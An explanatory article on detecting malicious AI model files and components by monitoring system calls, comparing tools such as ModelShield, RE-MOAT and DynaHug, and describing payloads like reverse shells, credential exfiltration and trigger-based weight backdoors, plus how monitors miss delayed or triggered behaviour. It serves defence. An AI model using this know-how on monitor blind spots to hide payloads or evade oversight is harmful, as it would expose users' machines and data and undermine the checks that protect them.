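# Monitoring the network calls and file access of AI components to find backdoors

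## What can be hidden in an AI component, and what would it do to the machine?

Monitoring the network calls and file access of AI components is a computer-security technique. A defender runs part of an AI system, records what it does to the machine (which files it opens, which programs it starts, which addresses it contacts) and treats departures from its normal work as possible signs of hidden malicious behaviour. The idea predates modern AI and comes from host-based intrusion detection, in which defenders profile how a program normally interacts with its operating system and investigate when the pattern changes.

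The technique has a new use in AI because practitioners increasingly download trained models instead of training their own. Hugging Face, the dominant public hub for such models, hosts more than two million, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). Strangers made most of what a user finds there, and some of it can run code.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

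An AI component is any part of a deployed AI system that runs on a machine. The model file stores the model and consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's outputs. A loading library, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or Keras, reads the file from disk and rebuilds the model in memory. An inference server keeps the model running and passes users' inputs to it. An agent also has a harness, which is software that receives the model's structured requests (tool calls) and carries them out, for example by running a command or reading a file. All of these depend on ordinary software packages.

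The library, server, harness, tools and packages are programs, and each can do whatever the user account running it can do. Some are more exposed than their users may expect. TensorFlow's developers write in their security policy that its built-in server, which they intend only for internal communication, has no authorization step and runs the models it receives without checking them. Anyone who can reach the server over the network can therefore run code on the machine.

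Weights are numbers that the library multiplies with other numbers, so they do nothing by themselves. A model file is harder to classify because some formats hold only weights, while others also hold instructions.

### Why loading a model can run a program

The best-known risky format is pickle, Python's standard way of turning an object in memory into a stream of bytes and back. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, including the names of functions and classes for the loader to import and call. This allows pickle to restore a very wide range of Python objects, but it also means that a hostile file can make the loader call a function that starts a program. Python's *pickle* documentation warns users never to load pickle data from an untrusted source. It contrasts the format with JSON, a text format for plain data, where loading an untrusted file does not by itself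 allow arbitrary code to run.

PyTorch uses pickle by default, as its *Serialization semantics* explains. *BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, announced that from version 2.6 the library loads files in a restricted mode, `weights_only`, which permits only an allowlist of functions needed to load plain weights. Files containing a whole model, including its architecture, no longer load unless the user turns the restriction off. The restriction has not always worked. OSV's *PyTorch* advisory, in a public database of software flaws, describes a way to run code despite it, and GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* reports another flaw that could let a crafted file corrupt memory and perhaps run code.

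TensorFlow's developers treat a model as a program and advise users to treat an untrusted model as untrusted code. A TensorFlow model is a computation graph, a network of operations that the library executes, and those operations can do more than arithmetic. Zhu, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, built attacks from TensorFlow's own functions for file access and network messaging. Nabeel and Starov (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, found that scanners on the model hubs missed some abuse of this kind because they check for a fixed set of suspicious functions without analysing what a function can do.

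Keras files can include a "lambda layer", which can hold arbitrary Python commands, according to Kaspersky's *Trojans in AI models*. Keras has a safe mode meant to block such code. But Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, describe a vulnerability disclosed in early 2025 that let code run during loading with safe mode on. It relied on the way Keras assembles a model's parts and didn't need a lambda layer.

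Formats such as safetensors and GGUF address the problem by holding only data, so the loader has no instructions to follow. They are an improvement, but two gaps remain. First, Digregorio and colleagues point out that sharing only weights shifts trust to whoever supplies the model's architecture, any custom layers, the code that prepares inputs, and the packages behind them. Second, data can make legitimate code do the wrong thing. TensorFlow's policy gives the example of a program that builds a file path from text stored in a checkpoint (a saved set of a model's values), which lets whoever writes the checkpoint influence which file the program opens.

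### System calls, and two kinds of harm

A program has to ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a network address, and each request is a system call. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a detector built around these calls. An attacker can disguise a file in many ways, but its effects on the machine still require system calls. The calls are hard to analyze because one ordinary load can produce thousands, most of them from the library. Working out which component caused which call is a separate problem.

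What counts as normal behavior depends on the lifecycle phase. During loading, the library reads the model file and rebuilds the model. During inference, the model turns inputs into outputs without changing its weights. During training, the library updates the weights. Reading a large model file is expected during loading, but connecting to a remote server is suspicious if the file is already on the local disk. A defender who watched only the loading phase would have missed 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face in spring 2026, because those 19 acted only when something ran the loaded model. The other 22 acted during loading.

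Such records can expose harms such as exfiltration, which means sending data out without permission. Ali and Case describe a file that was disguised as a small add-on for fine-tuning a model. While loading, it started a command shell and collected the user name, host name and system version. It also read the machine's list of accounts and gathered the environment variables, settings where programs often keep access keys. It sent the results to four outside addresses over encrypted web connections. Each of these steps involved system calls.

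A reverse shell instead opens a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's and attaches a command line to it, so that the attacker can type commands as if sitting at the keyboard. Because the connection is outgoing, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. Ali and Case found a live example in a repository that presented itself as a version of the language model Qwen2. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, although the model's weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes. Users had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield flagged it. In the recorded trace, the loading call started a chain of new processes that led to a command shell and an attempted outbound connection, none of which a language model needs to load.

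### Three places for hidden behaviour

Both of those cases involved a code payload, meaning malicious instructions in the model file that run when somebody loads or uses it. The payload can be traced on the host through the files it touches, the processes it starts and the addresses it contacts. Payloads can also arrive by routes other than public hubs. mikaylagawarecki cites an incident in which an intern at the technology company ByteDance attacked a large training cluster, in part by planting code in model checkpoints.

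An attacker can also tamper with a library or tool around the model. Malicious code placed there runs whenever a program installs, imports or calls that software, even if the model file contains only clean weights. It leaves the same sorts of trace as a code payload, but these may be harder to pick out because a library or tool can have legitimate reasons to open files and use the network. A model file can also carry an attack into a library. One of Zhu and colleagues' test models writes a new Python file that other programs import in place of widely used packages. A monitor could record the write as it happened, but someone who inspected only the model afterwards would miss the new file.

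Software can also bring a risky model with it. Nguyen and colleagues traced 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, and found references to them in more than 5,000 code repositories, 185 software packages and over 1,200 deployed applications. "Flagged" here means vulnerable or unsafe, a much wider class than deliberately malicious, so these figures measure exposure and are weak evidence of how many attacks took place.

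A weight backdoor needs no malicious program. The attacker trains hidden behaviour into the weights, for instance by adding doctored examples to the training data, and the behaviour appears only in the presence of a trigger, such as a particular phrase, image or date. Kaspersky describes a similar attack in which researchers altered an object detector so that it ignored people whenever a cup was also in the picture. They added a branch to the model's computation graph and left its training alone, so this is not strictly a weight backdoor, but the effect on the host is the same. The detector still takes in a picture and returns a list of objects, and when it leaves a person out, it opens no extra files, starts no processes and sends no data to unfamiliar addresses.

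When Digregorio and colleagues timed their monitor, they found that the time it added to inference depended little on the model's size, because the matrix operations that make up most of a model's work generate no system calls.

A code payload or a compromised library must use the operating system to steal a file or open the machine to an outsider, while a weight backdoor can do its damage entirely through a wrong answer. Whether monitoring can detect an attack depends more on the kind of harm than on where the attack is hidden. A code payload that only altered a model's answers in memory could be just as hard to detect, and Digregorio and colleagues accordingly limit their claims to attacks on the host, leaving out attacks on predictions. In an agent, a weight backdoor may also lead to system calls, because the harness may turn a corrupted output into a command.

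### Static scanners and how to score a detector

The usual alternative to watching a component run is a static scanner, which inspects a file without running it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, searches pickle files for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Static scanners are fast and can catch code that would never have run during a test. Their weakness is that the same function may be harmless or harmful depending on what the file passes to it.

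Comparisons between detectors often use three measures, which one set of counts can explain. Ali and Case ran several tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious model files. ModelScan, a static scanner, flagged 75 of the malicious files and 16 of the harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of malicious files that the tool flags: 75 of 84, or 89%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags: 16 of 252, or 6.3%.
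- Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious: 75 of 91, or 82%.

Precision depends heavily on how common malicious files are. A quarter of the files in that test set were malicious. If only 10 in 10,000 were, and the tool kept the same recall and false-positive rate, it would flag about 9 malicious files and 634 harmless ones, and precision would fall from 82% to about 1.4%.

### A trial run is not production monitoring

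The term "runtime monitoring" is used for two different activities. The first is a trial run before adoption, in which the defender loads the component in a sandbox (an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it), gives it some input, records its system calls and decides whether to use it. ModelShield works this way. It predicts what kind of input a model takes and generates a random image or a random sequence of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) accordingly. It takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model.

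A trial run is safe and repeatable, but it covers only what happens during the trial. Ali and Case acknowledge that a payload may stay inactive if it depends on a specific input, a feature of the environment or a delay. A model that crashes because a software package is missing may also never reach its payload. Digregorio and colleagues excluded 10,815 of 88,789 downloaded files from their main survey because they needed packages missing from the test environment.

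The other activity is continuous monitoring in production, while the component serves real users. The component now receives real inputs on real dates, so a trigger that was absent from the trial may appear, and a monitor can record any system calls that follow. But real data is now at risk, and an alert may come only after it has been stolen. The monitoring must also add little enough overhead to be left running. Digregorio and colleagues present their tool, RE-MOAT, as a scanner for model files, and say that a live version would need a different tracing method because theirs interrupts the program too often. Error rates from trial runs, which make up most of the published evidence on model files, therefore may not apply to a busy server.

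The word "sandbox" adds to the confusion. When TensorFlow's developers tell users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, they mean containment, which restricts what a model can do for as long as it runs. Containment limits the damage even if nobody monitors the model, but without a record of what the model tried to do, its owner may never learn that it was malicious.

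## How does a monitor record an action and find out what caused it?

A trial run and a production monitor both start from a log of the requests that a component makes to the operating system. The raw log is hard to use because it identifies open files by number and network destinations by the memory address where each is stored. It also mixes the component's requests with those of all the software around it. A monitor therefore has to decode the requests it records and trace them to a cause.

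### Why monitors watch the system-call boundary

A monitor could instead run inside the AI framework (PyTorch, TensorFlow or Keras) and log which functions the program calls. This log would be easier to read, because a call to `torch.load` means that PyTorch is loading a model. Digregorio and colleagues rejected this design for RE-MOAT because attacks that misuse the framework's own functions look legitimate from inside it. They cite another 2025 flaw in Keras, which let a model file use ordinary loading code to switch off safe mode. A monitor that ran entirely inside the framework could be manipulated in the same way.

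The kernel, the core of the operating system, is better protected because code in a model file runs with the rights of the user who loaded it, and by default only privileged users can add monitoring programs to the kernel. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) write in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* that kernel logs work for any application but are harder to interpret than an application's own logs. An attack that only corrupts a program's memory may leave no trace in kernel logs, but the attacker's next actions usually leave one.

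### Ways to record a system call

Linux offers several recording methods, which differ in how much they capture, how much they slow the program and whether they can stop an action.

| Method | What it sees | Cost | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ptrace`, used by `strace` | Each system call, its arguments and the program's memory | High | Yes, while the program is paused |
| seccomp filter | The call's number and simple numeric arguments | Negligible | Yes |
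| eBPF on tracepoints or kprobes | System calls and most kernel functions, with arguments | Low to moderate | No |
| Linux security modules, including eBPF on their hooks | Security-relevant operations, such as opening a file | Low to moderate | Yes |

Debuggers and the command-line tool `strace` use `ptrace`. With `ptrace`, the kernel pauses the program at each system call and hands control to the monitor, which can inspect the arguments and anything else in the program's memory. According to *Low-level I/O Monitoring for Scientific Workflows* (2024), this gives the most detailed view of an application, and the monitor can follow child processes by tracing the calls that create them. The pauses slow the program. *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* (2019) measured an average slowdown of 113% with `strace`, so programs took more than twice as long.

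A seccomp filter is a small set of rules that the kernel runs at every system call. According to *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), the filter can allow the call, make it fail, kill the program or pass the call to a `ptrace` monitor. The last option lets a defender combine seccomp with `ptrace`, so that only the interesting calls pause the program. The filter can read the processor's registers but not the program's memory. When a program opens a file, the register holds only the memory address of the file's name, so the filter can't distinguish a model file from the machine's list of accounts. A variant called the seccomp notifier passes the decision to an ordinary program outside the kernel. This allows more elaborate rules, but in *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) a very simple system call ran 45.4 times slower with the notifier than with an eBPF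 filter.

With eBPF, an administrator loads small programs into the running kernel. The kernel first checks each program and rejects it if it might run forever or touch memory it shouldn't. The program then runs whenever execution reaches the point where the administrator attached it. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) explains that this point determines what the monitor can do. The monitor can only observe if it uses tracepoints, which are built into the kernel for observation, or kprobes, which attach to almost any kernel function. To refuse an action, the eBPF program must be attached to a Linux Security Module (LSM) hook, which the kernel calls before it completes a sensitive operation. Established access-control systems such as SELinux and AppArmor also use these hooks.

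LSM hooks also give a more trustworthy record. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take the address of at least one piece of data in the program's own memory. If that data changes after the monitor reads it but before the kernel does, the log may show the wrong file. An LSM hook runs after the kernel has made its own copy. But one LSM operation may correspond to several different system calls, so the monitor loses some detail about how the program made its request.

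Houssel and colleagues also measured how much processor time eBPF recording adds. Tracepoint programs added 1.43% while a server accepted 50,000 web connections, 1.22% while a program started 50,000 processes and 8.63% while another wrote 50,000 files. LSM programs added 0.89%, 1.13% and 7.27% in the same tests. The LSM programs also recorded whether the kernel had allowed the action. Tracepoint programs need a second recording step to do this, which roughly doubles their work. Recording file activity added the most processor time, which matters for AI components because loading a model consists largely of reading files. Each test recorded only one kind of event, so a monitor that follows dozens of system calls will use more processor time.

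A fast monitor may still lose events. In tests by Houssel and colleagues, four tools that assemble events into a graph of causes and effects lost 90 to 100% of events in most workloads. A fifth tool, eAudit, recorded 81 kinds of system call and lost no events, but it outputs only raw events, so other software must build the graph. Lost events are a serious problem for attribution, because one missing record of a new process can cut the link between a model and everything that process does.

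General security products include these methods. Falco uses eBPF or a kernel module to raise alerts on Linux, while Sysmon records similar signals on Windows and Linux. Tetragon can block actions, but Galletta notes that it evaluates each event separately. His own system, BPFence, keeps a history of events in the kernel, so it can respond to a sequence of actions that can each be innocent on their own. For example, one rule stops a process from starting a program only if the process has already read a login key and then tried to connect to another machine through the remote-login service.

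In *eBPF-PATROL*, Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues (2025) report a monitor that slowed three standard workloads by 2.5% or less and blocked every attack they tried. Their performance figures are plausible, but the blocking claim needs more support. They describe a separate program that checks the rules without making the kernel wait, and its decisions took 23 microseconds on average, so a system call could finish before the decision arrived.

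Digregorio and colleagues point out that none of these general products was built around the lifecycle of a model. A rule for a whole server has to permit everything the server needs in any phase, so it can't treat a network connection during loading differently from one during inference.

### Turning a raw event into a readable one

Suppose a code payload reads a private key and sends it to a remote server. The kernel's record of the read contains a number, such as 7, instead of the key file's name. This number is a file descriptor, which the kernel assigns when a program opens a file and the program then uses to refer to that file. The record of the connection contains only the memory address of a structure that holds the destination.

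ModelShield identifies file paths and network addresses inside the kernel. When a process opens a file, an eBPF program saves the path with the file descriptor, then looks it up when the process reads or writes. For a connection, it copies the IP address and port from the structure during the call, because the structure's memory address is useless afterwards. It sends the event only when the call returns, so that the event can include the number of bytes actually read or sent.

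The kernel's limits on eBPF programs make more elaborate processing difficult, so ModelShield does the remaining translation outside the kernel. Each event arrives as a fixed-size record containing the system call's raw arguments and a code for the call. ModelShield converts the code to a name, works out whether the program opened a file for reading or writing, and puts equivalent network addresses into a single form. It then adds a general label such as `File.open`, so that one detection rule can cover the several Linux system calls that open files.

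The name of a call isn't always enough to choose the right label. `mmap` may reserve memory or give the program access to a file, and `clone` may create a thread (a strand of work within a process) or a new process. RE-MOAT checks the arguments to tell these cases apart. It sorts the results into file, device, network, process and system actions and keeps details such as the path, so reading `model.pt` counts as a different action from writing to it or from reading the list of accounts. However, Houssel and colleagues note that full file paths can be unreliable inside containers, which package software in an isolated environment.

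### One model load, thousands of system calls

A decoded event shows what happened, but not why. Ali and Case explain that the thousands of system calls behind a single load have several sources. Some come from PyTorch and others from third-party packages. CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics processors, also makes calls when it starts up, and so does the dynamic linker, which finds and loads shared libraries. The kernel doesn't distinguish between calls from these sources.

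A monitor that doesn't account for this problem can attribute an action to the wrong component. Digregorio and colleagues describe a model that an earlier tool, ModelTracer, flagged as unsafe because the process created a network socket during loading. The socket request came from a dependency of Hugging Face's library, and the model file contained no malicious payload.

One simple remedy is to give each component its own container. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) used the monitoring tool Sysdig to match system calls to containers, and through them to software packages. This works for a package tested alone, but it does not separate a model from the framework that loads it, because they run in the same process and container.

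### How ModelShield labels system calls

ModelShield attaches a label to the loading or inference call and carries it down to the kernel. It does so in five steps:

1. When Python imports a framework, ModelShield replaces its loading and inference functions with wrappers that do the same job. Once a model has loaded, ModelShield also wraps the model's own methods, since these may include ways to run it that nobody could have listed in advance.
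2. When a program calls a wrapped function, the wrapper writes an identifier and the current phase into a table in the kernel. It files the entry under the number of the thread that made the call. The original function then runs on that thread.
3. At every system call, an eBPF program looks up the thread's number and copies the identifier and phase into the event. It ignores processes that have nothing to do with the trial.
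4. When a thread starts another thread or process, eBPF programs copy the parent's entry to the child. Frameworks also reuse a pool of existing threads for unrelated tasks, so ModelShield sets a fresh entry before each task begins.
5. A child may make system calls before its entry is ready. ModelShield keeps a record of parents and children outside the kernel, which it uses to give these late events the parent's label. If its other records don't settle the matter, it assigns the event to the model under test.

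The reverse shell disguised as a Qwen2 model shows why the copying in step 4 matters. The attempted connection came from a process three generations below the one that loaded the model. A monitor that labelled only the original Python process would have recorded the file being opened but missed the connection attempt. ModelShield copied the label at each of the three process creations, so its log linked the attempt to the call that loaded the model.

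As Ali and Case describe it, this mechanism only partly separates the model's behaviour from the noise of the framework and its environment, although they say that it does separate them. It excludes activity outside the labelled call, but PyTorch's own file reads during `torch.load` happen on the same thread as the payload's and receive the same label. The label identifies the operation that led to a system call, but detection rules are still needed to determine whether the call was normal for that operation.

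The wrappers also run inside the Python process, so the objection to monitoring within the framework partly applies to them. The risk is smaller because the kernel records the events. If a wrapper failed, ModelShield would lose the precise label but could still record the event and assign it to the model under test. Ali and Case assume that an attacker hasn't tampered with the framework or with ModelShield before the trial begins.

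### How RE-MOAT traces between two signals

RE-MOAT uses timing instead of labels. Its control program first imports the framework, checks for a graphics processor and triggers any other setup that a library normally postpones until first use. Digregorio and colleagues estimate they had to handle about 20 such initialisations. The program then sends a marker signal, calls the framework function that loads or runs the model, and sends another marker signal. The tracer records system calls only between the two signals.

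Every action in that window counts towards the verdict on the model, whether the instructions came from the model file or the framework. Digregorio and colleagues chose not to separate the two sources because an attacker can abuse both. In the case that misled ModelTracer, RE-MOAT had already loaded the package that made the stray network request, so the request fell outside the window.

This approach is simpler, but if the analyst's preparation misses a library that sets itself up on first use, that library's activity will fall inside the window and may cause a false alarm. The trace also ends at the second signal, so delayed activity requires separate monitoring. A time window would be harder to use on a busy server, where many requests overlap. ModelShield's thread labels look better suited to that setting, although Ali and Case tested them only on individual models.

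### Reading the call stack

Neither tool is designed to identify which software package inside a program made a request. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) does this for programs written in Go, whose build process combines the main program and all its packages into one file. At each system call, it uses eBPF to capture the call stack, which is the chain of functions that led to the call. It then matches each function to its package, skips Go's standard library and attributes the call to the nearest remaining package.

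In tests with malicious behaviour planted in real projects, GoLeash identified the responsible packages in 98% of cases, compared with 32% for monitoring that treated the program as a whole. It added 1.3% to 5.1% overhead. A similar tool could help with compromised libraries in AI systems, but GoLeash supports only Go, and most users of AI frameworks work in Python.

### What the monitoring costs

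Digregorio and colleagues measured RE-MOAT on a laptop without using a graphics processor. Setup took between 0.126 and 2.273 seconds on average, depending on the framework and phase, and tracing added between 0.001 and 3.224 seconds. The time that tracing adds to a load grows roughly in line with the size of the file, because a larger file takes more system calls to read. This added time shrinks as a share of the total loading time, since the load itself also takes longer.

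ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds to scan a model, including loading and running it but not downloading it. It finished 90% of scans within 35.5 seconds, and the slowest took almost 299 seconds, with a limit of 300. Classifying the events took a median of 0.16 seconds. These figures don't show whether ModelShield is faster than RE-MOAT, because RE-MOAT's figures measure the time added by monitoring, ModelShield's measure the entire scan, and the two tools ran on different hardware.

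At ModelShield's average speed, one instance can scan about 4,856 models a day. It would need more than 400 days to scan two million models, roughly the number on Hugging Face, although a hub could divide the work among many machines. ModelScan took a median of 2.33 seconds per model in the same tests.

These numbers also show why `ptrace` suits a scanner such as RE-MOAT. A scanner runs each model briefly, usually with nobody waiting for an answer, so a detailed record is worth a few extra seconds. A production server makes system calls to receive each request and return each answer, and `ptrace` would pause it at each call. The relative slowdown would probably be worst for small, fast models, because they spend less time on arithmetic, which `ptrace` doesn't interrupt.

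An eBPF program can record the call in the kernel without handing control to another process. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes this kind of tracing as practical even for high-performance production systems. RE-MOAT could use such a tracer without other changes to its design, but Digregorio and colleagues have evaluated only the `ptrace` version.

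## Which file and process actions give a malicious component away?

A monitor needs rules to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, even when its record of system calls links each call to a phase. Designers of intrusion-detection systems traditionally write these rules in one of two ways. Misuse detection looks for signs of known attacks, while anomaly detection describes normal behaviour and flags departures from it. RE-MOAT uses anomaly detection, with a list of permitted actions for each phase. ModelShield is closer to misuse detection and looks for sequences of actions that attacks tend to produce.

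### Why models are easier to profile than other programs

Anomaly detection has a history of false alarms because harmless programs behave so differently. Digregorio and colleagues give the example of two text editors that do the same job but may keep their temporary files in different places, so a write that is routine for one would be strange for the other. A single list of allowed writes for all text editors would have to be very loose, or it would flag many harmless ones.

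Models vary less because the framework supplies most of the code that runs. An image classifier and a language model may differ greatly in size and purpose, but PyTorch loads both by reading a file, reserving memory and filling it with numbers. A larger model causes more reads of the same kind. Digregorio and colleagues therefore treat each model as a variation within what its framework can do, not as a separate program, so one profile of "PyTorch, loading" can cover a very large number of models.

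Splitting the profile by phase narrows it further, because the loading profile can leave out work that PyTorch does at other times, such as saving checkpoints.

This argument is weaker for models that come with a lot of their own software. Digregorio and colleagues tested it by installing ten extra packages that some models needed. Once they set the packages to start before monitoring began, the profiles needed no changes. The profiles also worked across two versions each of Keras and PyTorch. But models commonly use these kinds of packages, so the result provides little evidence about inference servers or agent tools, which open files and start programs for other reasons.

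### Lists of expected actions

RE-MOAT implements a general design called MOAT, which Digregorio and colleagues define with four sets:

- $A$ contains every action a program could take that affects or queries its host.
- $A_{exp}$ contains the actions that an analyst expects in a given context, such as Keras during inference.
- $A_{unexp} = A \setminus A_{exp}$ contains all the others.
- $A_{mal} \subseteq A_{unexp}$ contains the unexpected actions whose goal is to harm the system.

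A monitor can only check whether an action is in $A_{exp}$ and treat everything else as suspect. It can't directly tell whether an action is in $A_{mal}$, because that depends on the attacker's purpose. The method works well if $A_{unexp}$ is only slightly larger than $A_{mal}$, since any harmless action in $A_{unexp}$ causes a false alarm.

Under the definition, every malicious action is also outside the expected set. This is true of a real list only if its author has checked that an attacker can't misuse the entries. For example, an entry that allowed a model to read any file would make the theft of a private key look normal.

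RE-MOAT keeps the path and type of access with each action because a program can use the same system call to read a file it needs and one it doesn't. Loading a model requires reading `model.pt`, for example, but not a password file. A list that only distinguished between types of system call would have to permit both reads or prevent the model from loading.

To build RE-MOAT's lists, Digregorio and colleagues first generated 600 harmless models, 100 in each of six categories: complete PyTorch models, two kinds of PyTorch weights, two Keras formats and TensorFlow's standard format. They ran each model in the relevant phases and recorded its actions. They then ran about 1,000 models from Hugging Face, in case real models used parts of the frameworks that the generated ones had missed.

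An analyst checked each new action by hand, assuming that the model might be hostile. If an attacker could abuse a proposed list entry, the analyst narrowed it, for instance by permitting individual files instead of a whole folder. If the action came from a library starting up, RE-MOAT could start that library before the trace began. Digregorio and colleagues finished the lists before testing any malicious models, so they didn't adjust the lists to fit the attacks.

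RE-MOAT has five short lists, one each for PyTorch loading, PyTorch inference, Keras loading, Keras inference and TensorFlow inference. Each has 4 to 21 entries, and because the lists overlap, there are only 27 different entries. Checking one action took between 10 minutes and 3 hours. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst could add a new framework in one or two working days.

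In outline, the list for loading a PyTorch model permits the process to:

- read files in the Python installation and the model's own folder;
- write to the temporary locations that PyTorch uses for loading;
- print output and error messages;
- change its own internal state;
- ask for the time.

The outline has no entry for using the network or starting another program. Keras and TensorFlow need some actions that it leaves out. Both may start `uname`, which reports the operating system's name and version, so a rule against starting any program would flag some harmless models. TensorFlow may also read details of the processor during inference.

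How well these lists work also depends on how the defender sets up the machine. A PyTorch model is allowed to read its own folder, so RE-MOAT would not warn the defender if the model read access keys stored there.

An allowlist can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. While studying harmless Keras models, Digregorio and colleagues noticed in RE-MOAT's file records that one type of layer loaded a second model from outside the original file, which RE-MOAT had no rule about. They realised that an attacker could use this to get around Keras's safe mode and reported it privately. The Keras team confirmed the flaw, which it already knew about but had not made public.

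### Patterns of harmful actions

Ali and Case started from the attacks. ModelShield has 195 patterns, which they derived mainly from reported malicious models and documented attack techniques. The patterns fall into eight classes:

| Class | Patterns | Example of an effect on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of sensitive information | 83 | The process reads a login key and sends it out |
| System manipulation | 34 | The process deletes system logs |
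| Backdoor or persistence | 21 | The process changes a file that runs at login |
| Remote control | 16 | An outsider gains a command line |
| Malicious code execution | 15 | The process starts a shell |
| Privilege escalation | 11 | The process gains administrator rights |
| Ransomware | 8 | The process encrypts the user's files |
| Cryptojacking | 7 | The process mines cryptocurrency |

A pattern is an ordered series of steps, such as opening a file, reading it, connecting to a remote machine and sending data. A step can specify a path or a type of access, and some steps are optional. ModelShield goes through the events from each phase once, tracking its progress through each pattern separately. A pattern matches when its required steps have occurred in order, even if other events occur between them.

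This flexibility is necessary because an attack's system calls are mixed with thousands of others, but it also lets unrelated events complete a pattern by accident. Ali and Case give the example of `/etc/hosts`, the file where a computer keeps its own list of machine names and addresses. A harmless program may read this file to look up an address and separately connect to a server to download weights. It has then read a system file, opened a connection and sent data, in the same order as a program stealing data would.

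ModelShield reduces such mistakes by requiring related steps to share something:

- **A path.** A read or write counts only if it uses the file that the process opened in the earlier step.
- **A socket.** A socket is the operating system's endpoint for a connection. Data sent counts only if it leaves through the socket that made the suspicious connection.
- **A byte count.** The amount sent must be plausible given the amount read.

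The byte-count check can't require an exact match because programs often convert data before sending it. Base64, a common text encoding, makes data about 1.33 times as large, and hexadecimal doubles its size. A 2,400-byte key would become about 3,200 bytes in Base64 or 4,800 in hexadecimal, and the web request around it would add more. ModelShield allows for these increases. In the hosts-file example, the download request would match only if it were about as large as the file.

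The byte count is the weakest of the three links because two unrelated transfers may be similar in size by chance, while a shared path or socket shows that two steps involved the same object.

Some attacks don't have a fixed length. Ransomware opens, reads and overwrites one file after another, so ModelShield looks for this cycle across different files. It looks for long exchanges of sent and received data to detect cryptocurrency mining.

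Ali and Case say ModelShield flags access to a sensitive file only if a later step has an observable effect, such as sending data or running code. Their published examples don't follow this rule consistently. One pattern matches when a process opens and reads a credential file during inference, even if no later step follows. But in another test, ModelShield missed a model that only read a sensitive file.

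Waiting for a second step makes sense in a trial run, but not on a production server that holds real data. A defender there has good reason to act as soon as a model reads a private key, because models don't normally need one to load or run inference.

Patterns also cover only behaviour that somebody has thought to describe. To look for gaps, Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5, a language model, the traces of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed as harmless. GPT-5.5 found one whose hidden payload started `touch`, a standard program that can create an empty file. Ali and Case confirmed the finding and added a pattern, bringing the total to 195. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, including one where it misread routine file checks as hidden code.

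None of RE-MOAT's published lists permits a model to start `touch`, so a similar allowlist would have flagged the action without a new rule. But an allowlist also flags any harmless action that its author didn't anticipate, which a pattern matcher would usually ignore. A matched pattern also gives the analyst a likely explanation, while an action that isn't on the allowlist only shows that something unusual happened.

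### Two simpler designs

ModelTracer, the earlier tool that wrongly flagged a stray network socket as an attack, looks for a fixed set of calls during loading. According to Digregorio and colleagues, these include creating a socket, connecting it, starting a program, changing a file's permissions, and calling Python's `exec` and `eval` functions, which run text as code. ModelTracer treats any of these calls as a sign of malicious behaviour, whatever the circumstances.

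This rule is easy to understand, but it ignores the details that separate harmless calls from harmful ones. In *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026), ModelTracer flagged a harmless model that created a socket and assigned it to the loopback address, which a computer uses to communicate with itself. The fixed set also has no entry for reading or writing a file, so an attack that only altered the user's startup files could go unnoticed.

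Nambiar and colleagues propose DynaHug, a tool that learns normal behavior from examples. It groups PyTorch models by task, such as text generation, because models with the same purpose should behave similarly. By default, it takes the 2,000 most-liked models for a task on Hugging Face, assuming that popular models are less likely to be malicious. It loads them in a container and uses `strace` to count how often each system call occurs.

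DynaHug then trains a one-class support vector machine on these counts. It learns a boundary around a single type of example, here harmless models, and treats anything outside it as abnormal. Training only on harmless models suits a field with millions of them and few known malicious ones, although Nambiar and colleagues chose the classifier's settings using a validation set that was half malicious.

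They also compared different kinds of information about the calls, using 2,025 harmless text-generation models and 2,025 malicious ones:

| Information given to the classifier | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each call occurred | 0 | 339 |
| How often each call occurred | 1 | 14 |
| Both, plus pairs of consecutive calls | 33 | 1 |
| All of these, plus which process made each call in a pair | 51 | 1 |

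Checking only whether unusual calls were present exposed 83% of the malicious models. Counting the calls exposed most of the rest, probably because some payloads mainly use calls that also occur during normal loading. Checking the order of the calls caught nearly all the remaining malicious models but led to more false alarms. These results depend heavily on how Nambiar and colleagues built the test, since they made 2,000 of the 2,025 malicious models by adding known payloads to harmless models.

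DynaHug's counts leave out each call's arguments. A read of `model.pt` and a read of a private key both add one to the same total, so the classifier can't use the distinction that is central to MOAT. An alert shows only that the totals were unusual, so an analyst has to check a more detailed trace to find out which file the model accessed.

A classifier's accuracy also depends on which models it is trained on. When Ali and Case trained DynaHug on text-generation models and tested it on a mixed collection, it flagged every file, including the harmless ones. Nambiar and colleagues use grouping to handle differences between tasks and libraries. A classifier trained on only one group can misclassify those differences as attacks.

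### Which signals are strong, and which are weak

Neither Digregorio and colleagues nor Ali and Case report a separate error rate for each action, so any ranking of the actions has to be based on whether a harmless model would have any reason to perform them.

| Action during loading or inference | Strength as a signal | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a shell | Strong | None in RE-MOAT's published lists |
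| Reading a credential file, then sending a similar amount of data | Strong | Very unlikely |
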